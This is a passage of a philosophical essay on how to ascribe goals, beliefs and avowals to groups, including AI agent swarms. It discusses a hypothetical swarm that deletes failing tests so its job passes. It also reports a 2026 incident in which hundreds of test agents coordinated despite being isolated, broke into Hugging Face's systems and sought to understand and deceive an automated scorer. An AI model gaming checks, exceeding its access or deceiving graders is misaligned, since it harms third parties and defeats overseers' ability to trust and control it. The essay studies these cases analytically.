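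It can also be unclear whether a goal belongs to the whole group or the members just have matching goals. Suppose fifty volunteers each promise to collect £1,000 for a charity that needs £50,000, and ten of them fall ill. If each volunteer cares only about her own £1,000, the charity will end up with £40,000. If the others collect more to make up the difference, the goal of £50,000 predicts their behaviour better. That goal could belong to the group, to each volunteer, or to both, since a group and its members can both have goals. Even when it is clear what the goal is, it may be unclear who has it, as the two committees with the same members showed.

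### The swarm that deletes failing tests

A software company leaves a swarm of thirty agents to work on a program overnight. Twelve of the program's 400 automated tests are failing, and the job ends when no tests fail. The agents can edit both the program and the tests. In the morning, the engineers find that the swarm has deleted the twelve failing tests and changed nothing else.

The swarm may want working code and believe that the twelve tests are wrong. It may instead want the tests to pass, and treat a deleted test as no longer a problem. Or it may want to finish early, and have seen that deleting the tests was the quickest way. Each goal, combined with a suitable belief, predicts the deletion. Repeating the same job a thousand times might not rule out any of the three.

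The engineers need situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour. They can restore the original files and make one change at a time:

| Change | If it wants working code | If it wants passing tests | If it wants to finish early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the swarm about a serious fault that no test detects | Repairs the fault | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Let it end the job immediately, with tests it knows to be correct still failing | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops |
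| Forbid deletion, and offer a slow, sound repair or a quick patch that only satisfies the tests | Chooses the sound repair | Takes either | Chooses the patch |

The undetected fault distinguishes a group that wants working code from one that wants the tests to pass. The chance to stop distinguishes wanting the tests to pass from wanting to finish early, and the choice of repairs distinguishes wanting working code from wanting to finish early.

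An interpreter could still defend the goal she favours by changing what she says the swarm believes. If the swarm ignores the undetected fault, she might say that it wants working code but didn't believe the engineers. The engineers can check this by asking the swarm to write instructions for the program's users. If the instructions warn users to avoid the faulty feature, the swarm believes the fault is there, and her explanation fails. She could then offer another, but each one commits her to a further prediction. If she needs a new explanation after every experiment, the goal she ascribes isn't helping her predict anything.

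The engineers also need to find out whether the deletions came from the swarm as a whole or from a few of its members. Three agents might have deleted all twelve tests while the other twenty-seven were still looking for repairs. The engineers can check by removing those three and running the job again. If other agents then delete the tests, a goal of the whole swarm becomes a better explanation. If the remaining agents repair the program, the engineers should interpret the three agents rather than the swarm.

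"Finishing early" is similarly ambiguous. Each agent might want to finish its own share of the work, or the swarm might want to finish the whole job. The engineers could give one agent a very slow task and see what the others do after finishing their own. Agents that want only to finish their own share will stop, while a swarm that wants to finish the whole job will divide up the slow task.

### What did OpenAI's agents want?

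Investigators had to choose between several goals that could explain an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of them impossible, when some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

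The agents' search of another company's data fits two goals. They might have wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, which is the obvious explanation, or to understand how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer. What the agents believed helped to distinguish the two goals. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers they had to submit, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they still needed a way to deceive it.

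As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew this, and assumed the agents knew it too, would have concluded that they wanted something other than a passing score. Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs avoids this mistake, because the agents had read a paper that led them to expect the check.

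The evidence for the scorer goal is weaker when we look at the agents one by one. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. When it chose a main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand or get access to the scorer and roughly 30% wanted solutions or records. But an agent might want a record of another attempt because it could reveal how the scorer worked, and Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were "often ambiguous". They also didn't have time to check the sorting carefully.

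These counts ascribe goals to individual agents. Elsewhere, the investigators write that the agents with impossible tasks had a "common objective". They also describe what the agents achieved as a "collective", a word the agents used themselves. A common objective could belong to the group, or hundreds of agents could each have the same one. Some outside readers emphasised the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals. David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, called them a "complex mini-society of AIs".

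The best evidence for a goal beyond each agent's own score is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have had little reason to take that risk. But the behaviour could be explained by a group goal or by each agent wanting to help its peers, as with the volunteers who collected more than their share. Some of the agents also thought they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose. A more revealing experiment would have given an agent a sure way to pass its own test and checked whether it kept working for the others.

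### How to narrow the choice

Simplicity helps when rival ascriptions assume the same level of competence. The test-deleting swarm might want its tests to pass every day except public holidays. Until a holiday comes, this fits its behaviour as well as wanting them to pass every day, but an engineer can reasonably ignore it because the exception complicates the goal without explaining anything she has seen. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that simplicity can fail doesn't count against this, because they were also trying to infer how competent the agent was.

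Interventions are most useful when the observer chooses ones for which the rival goals lead to different predictions. New situations can also test the goals without any planning. A holiday will eventually test the strange goal, and a genuine claim from the travel agency will test the fraud team. After enough of these tests, the remaining goals should lead to the same predictions about nearly everything the observer wants to predict, and she can use whichever is easiest.

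It is harder to separate a goal from errors in pursuing it. Suppose the swarm now repairs most faults properly but deletes a correct test in one job out of fifty. It may want working code and sometimes misjudge a test, or it may want passing tests and delete one when an honest repair is too hard. To find out which, the engineers could replace its models with more capable ones. Misjudgements should then become rarer, while deletions that serve the swarm's goal may continue and become better hidden. But this comparison works only if the new models have the same goal as the old ones, which the engineers would have to assume.

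## Can a group speak for its own mind?

The engineers whose swarm sometimes deletes a correct test could ask it what it wants. Suppose the agent that summarises the swarm's work replies, "We aim to keep the code working." If a programmer said this, we would usually take her word for it, and we could complain if she then deleted the test. It isn't obvious that we should treat a statement from one of the swarm's thirty agents the same way.

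An agent is conversable if others can address it, ask it for reasons and hold it to what it says. Dennett's method doesn't require conversability, since it also works on mice. Pettit thinks conversability matters much more when we interpret groups of people.

### Robots and persons

Pettit's tidying robot stands up a fallen bottle without asking whether the bottle really fell. He calls this kind of agency non-personal. A personal agent forms some of its attitudes by judging whether propositions are true, and others can hold it to those judgements. A person can ask whether the bottle fell, look again, and decide that somebody laid it on its side to dry. If she ignores good evidence, someone else can point it out and expect her to change her mind or explain why she won't.

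Groups can have either kind of agency. The carmaker's committee forms beliefs by voting on propositions, such as whether gas will stay expensive. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) also counts ant colonies and beehives as group agents, because they pursue their goals despite changes in nesting sites, food and enemies. Each insect plays its part more or less mechanically, and the colony cannot speak for itself.

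In 2014 Pettit argued that, in ordinary practice, we are justified in calling a group of people an agent only if we have evidence that others engage with it as they would with a person. Direct evidence comes from dealing with the group ourselves, and indirect evidence from learning that other people do. One of his later examples, in which strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child, helps to explain why. The strangers act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan such helpful people would have made.

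During a single rescue, a lifeboat club might look much the same whether or not it is an agent, so we need to know how it would behave in other situations. A biologist can watch hundreds of hives cope with different conditions, but few people can watch one club long enough to see it do so. Even if they could, the members' own plans might explain whatever pattern they found. Asking the club whether it would launch in fog is much easier. If the answer contradicts the club's published rules, we can object and see whether the club changes the rules or the answer.

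Tollefsen's observer has indirect evidence of the kind Pettit has in mind. She seems to be a counterexample because she predicts Ford's prices without talking to anyone there, but she already knows that Ford signs contracts and answers complaints. Pettit's argument is weaker for AI collectives, because it depends on how little most of us can observe. An operator with a copy of the swarm can put the copy in a thousand situations and watch what it does, without asking it anything.

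### How people make themselves interpretable

McGeer and Pettit argued in *The self-regulating mind* (2002) that a system can meet the standards of rationality in two ways. It may meet them simply because it works that way, as the robot does, or it may also be able to recognise them as standards and check its own performance against them. They think human minds do both.

McGeer (2015) develops the idea in *Mind-making practices* by comparing people to chess players. An experienced player can often tell what her opponent is planning, because both have learned to play by the same rules and strategies. If he moves a rook diagonally, she tells him that rooks can't do that rather than looking for a new theory of how he plays, and one of them corrects the mistake. McGeer thinks we treat one another's beliefs and goals similarly. We learn what someone with a certain belief ought to do, try to do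 it ourselves, and object when others don't.

This may explain why people are often easier to understand than simpler creatures. We can see that a squirrel runs up a tree because it fears a dog, but we can understand in far more detail why a professor darts into her office to avoid a scheming colleague. McGeer acknowledges that language accounts for some of the difference, but she attributes much of the rest to shared norms. She points out that we understand people less well when we don't know their culture's norms.

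Her account also explains why hypocrisy annoys us. If a colleague says that recycling is important but throws her bottles in the general waste, we complain, and she may start recycling. If we only wanted to predict her, we could just conclude that she doesn't believe what she says. An interpreter who can complain has a way to make an ascription true, which Dennett's chess player doesn't have with the computer.

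An organisation can regulate itself like this too, as Rovane's philosophy department does when it corrects its own contradictions. An observer can then predict more from the department's published aims than if nobody there cared whether it met them.

### Reports, avowals and pledges

Suppose a friend tells you that she intends to move to Leeds, and a year later she hasn't moved. She could say that she had misread her own mind and never intended to go, or that she did intend to but changed her mind. Pettit uses these two excuses to distinguish three ways of speaking about one's own attitudes.

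| | "I was wrong about my own mind" | "I changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Available | Available |
| Avowal | Given up | Available |
| Pledge | Given up | Given up |

Someone who reports her own attitude can later say that she got it wrong, as she might get someone else's attitude wrong. Someone who avows an attitude gives up that excuse, and someone who pledges also gives up the excuse that she changed her mind. Giving up these excuses makes her words more credible because she has more to lose if she doesn't act on them.

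People can avow their beliefs because they don't usually discover them by looking inward. If someone asks whether you believe that a bridge is safe, you think about the bridge. McGeer therefore compares our authority over our own minds to an author's authority over a book. If someone says she believes the bridge is safe and then refuses to cross it, more careful introspection won't fix the problem. She needs to change what she says or does. She can fail like this fairly often and keep her authority, provided she responds when others point it out.

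Pettit thinks a group's statements about its own attitudes are always avowals. When a company's authorised voice says the company intends to offer a discount, the statement gives the company that intention. The voice doesn't rely on evidence about the company's mind, so the company can't later claim the evidence was misleading. The company can go further and pledge to keep the discount until December, if being known to keep its word is valuable enough. But it can't pledge to go on believing that gas will stay expensive, because a belief should change with the evidence.

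"Always" seems too strong, because Pettit also accepts that groups have beliefs nobody has voiced. If a company has endorsed p and "if p, then q", we can expect it to act as if q is true before anyone says so. A spokesperson could misdescribe such a belief. Ford's spokesperson might sincerely say that the company puts safety first, even if a decade of its decisions suggests otherwise. Although the company can set next month's prices by announcing them, an announcement can't determine what it has cared about for the past ten years.

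### What gives a spokesperson authority?

A spokesperson's words count as someone else's because people have arranged it that way. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, calls this proxy agency, where an act by one person or group counts as another having done something. When a company's lawyers file for bankruptcy, the company has filed, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States has entered into it.

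Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives the conditions for speaking through someone else. In March 2017 Barack Obama denied, through his spokesperson Kevin Lewis, that he had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. For Lewis's statement to count as Obama's denial, Obama had to authorise Lewis to speak for him, and the audience had to understand how spokespersons work and know that Lewis was one. Ludwig compares the role to that of a rook in chess. Any object can serve as a rook, but only if both players treat it as one.

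The denial committed Obama, not Lewis. On Ludwig's account, someone who asserts something entitles her audience to rely on it and to expect her to act accordingly. If she doesn't believe it or doesn't act on it, they can hold her accountable, even if she spoke through a proxy.

These conditions explain how a statement becomes the company's statement, but they don't yet explain why we should be able to predict what the company will do from it. Here Pettit borrows from Thomas Hobbes, who described merchants forming a company by letting one person speak for all of them. The spokesperson expresses what the company wants and, in doing so, directs its members. The spokesperson has this authority because the members acquiesce, meaning that they do what the spokesperson requires of them and let others do the same. They may acquiesce unwillingly, like workers who take a job to avoid starving, but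 they must know that they are contributing to what the group does.

Suppose the carmaker's spokesperson announces a discount and most dealers lower their prices, but one refuses. If head office tells him that he is breaking the company's word and he gives in, the announcement had authority even over him. If dozens of dealers refuse and nobody objects, the company has announced a discount it has little intention of giving. To speak for the company, a spokesperson must therefore be appointed, members must be ready to act on what she says, and somebody must correct those who don't. Ludwig's conditions cover the appointment, but an observer who wants to use her statement to predict what the company will do also has to check the other two.

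In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. Pettit says that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but it is hard to see how they could undertake this as a group unless they were already an agent. Perhaps they don't have to do it as a group, since each merchant could decide for himself to follow the spokesperson. Creditors who expect the company to keep its promises could also push it to become more unified. The puzzle hardly arises with software, because an engineer can set up the arrangement before the agents start.

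### When a group lies

In *Group assertion*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two ways groups assert things. Members may coordinate, as when stranded tourists write a message in the sand together. More often, an authorised spokesperson speaks for the group. Garibay Garcia rejects this analysis in *Authority and group assertion*, arguing that it doesn't cover every case of group assertion.

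Lackey argues that a group can assert something that no individual asserts. In the 3:AM interview *On testimony*, she describes members who each enter data into a system, which combines the data for a spokesperson to announce. For example, a hundred volunteers might each count the birds in one garden, and the society might announce that sparrows have declined by a third. No volunteer could have said this from her own count. But Lackey also thinks we can explain such cases entirely through individuals and the relations between them, so the announcement doesn't prove that the society has a mind of its own. Similarly, an AI agent that combines the findings of fifty others may produce a true statement that none of them could have made, without expressing any goal of the whole group.

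Lies are a problem for the view that a group's statements create its attitudes. If a company came to believe something just by saying that it did, it could never lie about its beliefs. *Group belief reconceived* describes a similar objection by Lackey to the theory that a group believes whatever its members jointly commit themselves to. She argues that this theory can't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies.

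The tobacco company Brown and Williamson is a good test case. It kept denying in public that cigarettes are addictive but didn't act as if it believed the denial, so the denial didn't give it the belief. Pettit can accept this if he requires members to act on a statement generally, not just repeat it. An interpretivist would add that the statement is one way to produce a pattern of behaviour, and that this pattern makes the statement true of the group.

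Lackey avoids the problem differently, by tying a group's belief to what enough of its operative members (roughly, those who make its decisions) believe. Both approaches imply that Brown and Williamson lied, assuming its executives had read the research. The approaches differ on the politicians who vote for an abortion ban that none of them privately supports. On Lackey's view, the group doesn't believe in the ban, so it is presumably lying if it says it does. An interpretivist would say the group does believe in the ban if it goes on to fund and defend it.

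A group can also mislead people without lying. If someone asks whether a heater is safe, a manufacturer that has closed its complaints address might truthfully reply that it has received no complaints. *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (Marsili, 2023) criticises Lackey's account of group assertion for failing to separate lying from misleading. The difference matters to someone who wants to hold the company to its words, because it never said that the heater was safe. But both a lie and a misleading reply would be poor guides to what the company believes.

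### An AI agent says "we"

Suppose a food bank uses twenty AI agents to send food from its warehouse to forty charities. One agent writes to the charities, "We aim to deliver fresh food within a day." This could be an avowal by the collective or merely text from one component, depending on how the other nineteen agents are connected to it.

In one version, the agent that writes the sentence produces a weekly newsletter from the delivery logs. Most fresh food has been arriving within a day, so the agent writes that this is the group's aim. No other agent reads the newsletter. The agents that plan the routes are only trying to keep costs down, and until now the cheapest routes have also been fast. Then a bridge closes and it becomes cheaper to hold each lorry until it is full, so milk waits for three days. When a charity complains, the newsletter agent apologises and promises to do better,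 but it doesn't pass the complaint on, and the milk is late again the following week. The sentence was one agent's mistaken guess about why deliveries had been quick.

In the other version, the same sentence comes from a coordinator whose policy statements go into a plan that every agent reads. When the bridge closes, the route planners send half-empty lorries the long way round. One of them tries to hold back some milk to save fuel, and a checking agent sends its plan back because it conflicts with the aim. A charity then complains that its lettuce took two days. The coordinator finds that the planners have been counting from when staff pack the food, not from when it reaches the warehouse. It accepts the complaint, and the planners start counting from arrival. In August a school club explains that it is closed at weekends and that Saturday deliveries rot on the step. The coordinator changes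 the aim for clubs like this one, and their food now arrives on Monday.

The sentence in the second version is an avowal because it binds what the agents do later, outsiders can challenge it, and the collective revises it in response to reasons. The last condition excludes a coordinator that gives in to anyone who asks often enough. The food bank could test this by having one charity repeat a demand ten times without giving a reason, and another make the same demand once with a good reason.

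The food bank can also test whether the agents' behaviour depends on the statement or the other way round. A third possibility is that the newsletter agent read the logs more carefully and accurately reported that the collective keeps costs down.

| Change | Avowal | Accurate report | Idle text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaking agent announces a different aim | The other agents change what they do | They carry on as before | They carry on as before |
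| One planner starts pursuing a different goal | Other agents correct it | The statement mentions the change | The statement stays the same |

An accurate report would still help the charities predict their deliveries, but they have some reason to doubt its accuracy. Models' written explanations are often unfaithful, and an agent summarising nineteen others has to rely on what they wrote. A claim that the job is done is especially doubtful, since multi-agent systems often fail at checking their finished work. An avowal should be judged by whether the agents live up to it afterwards, even if it doesn't accurately describe some earlier state of theirs. They can't live up to it if the next day's copies never see what today's copies said.

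McGeer's point about authority applies here too. One late delivery doesn't show that the collective never had the aim, especially if the agents then correct the fault. But if the milk is late every week and the coordinator apologises every time, the charities would do better to ascribe a different aim to it.

Whether the food bank has to stand by the sentence is a separate question. If its director authorised the newsletter agent to write to charities on the food bank's behalf, Ludwig's account suggests that the food bank has asserted the sentence through a proxy, even though no goal of the AI collective explains it. The charities may then rely on the newsletter and complain to the director. In that case "we" means the food bank, and an observer who took it to mean the twenty agents would misidentify the speaker.

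The coordinator might also be speaking only for itself, like a dictator whose group has no attitudes of its own. If the coordinator decides everything and the other agents simply obey, "we aim" means "I aim". There is more reason to ascribe the goal to the collective if other agents can raise objections that the coordinator has to reconcile, because they then help shape what it says. The charities could learn something about this by asking what happens when the route planners disagree with the coordinator.

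The agents that attacked Hugging Face called themselves a "collective", but using that word isn't enough to make the statement an avowal. We would need to know whether other agents treated such messages as binding, and whether anyone objected when an agent acted independently.

### What about groups that never speak?

If only conversable groups counted as agents, a group could avoid counting as one by keeping quiet. Suppose eight road-building firms secretly take turns to win contracts for fifteen years. When one firm goes bankrupt, the others recruit a replacement, and when the government changes its auction rules, they find a new way to share the work. The cartel never makes a statement, and its members would deny that it exists. Yet an observer could predict the bids very well by treating the cartel as an agent with the goal of keeping prices high.

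Pettit could reply that the cartel is conversable in private. Its members presumably tell each other what "we" agreed and reproach a firm that bids out of turn, so a recorded meeting would provide the indirect evidence he asks for. This is a good reply, and it shows that a group can have a voice that isn't public. But the investigators might have worked out the cartel's goal from fifteen years of bids before they found any recording.

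Suppose a swarm of drones without language searches a forest for a missing hiker. Each drone reacts to the positions of the others, and together they cover for one that crashes and search around a lake that isn't on the map. Pettit's treatment of bees suggests he would accept the swarm as a non-personal agent if it coped with enough different situations. His claim about evidence concerns how we ordinarily recognise groups of people as agents, so it doesn't exclude the drones. Used as a general test, it would exclude them but admit any network whose operator had given it a convincing spokesperson.

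The drones' silence still matters in practice. Rescuers can't ask the swarm to explain its route or get it to promise to search the valley first. To change what it does, they have to reprogram it or alter its surroundings.

They could also give the swarm a very simple voice. Ludwig counts a lantern in a church tower as an assertion, because the people watching knew what it meant. Suppose each drone shines a green light over ground that the swarm has searched, and the rescuers skip those areas. A rescuer then finds a recently dropped glove under a green light and presses a button to dispute it. If the light turns red and the nearest drones return to search again, the rescuers can challenge what the swarm has told them, although they still can't ask it why it missed the glove.
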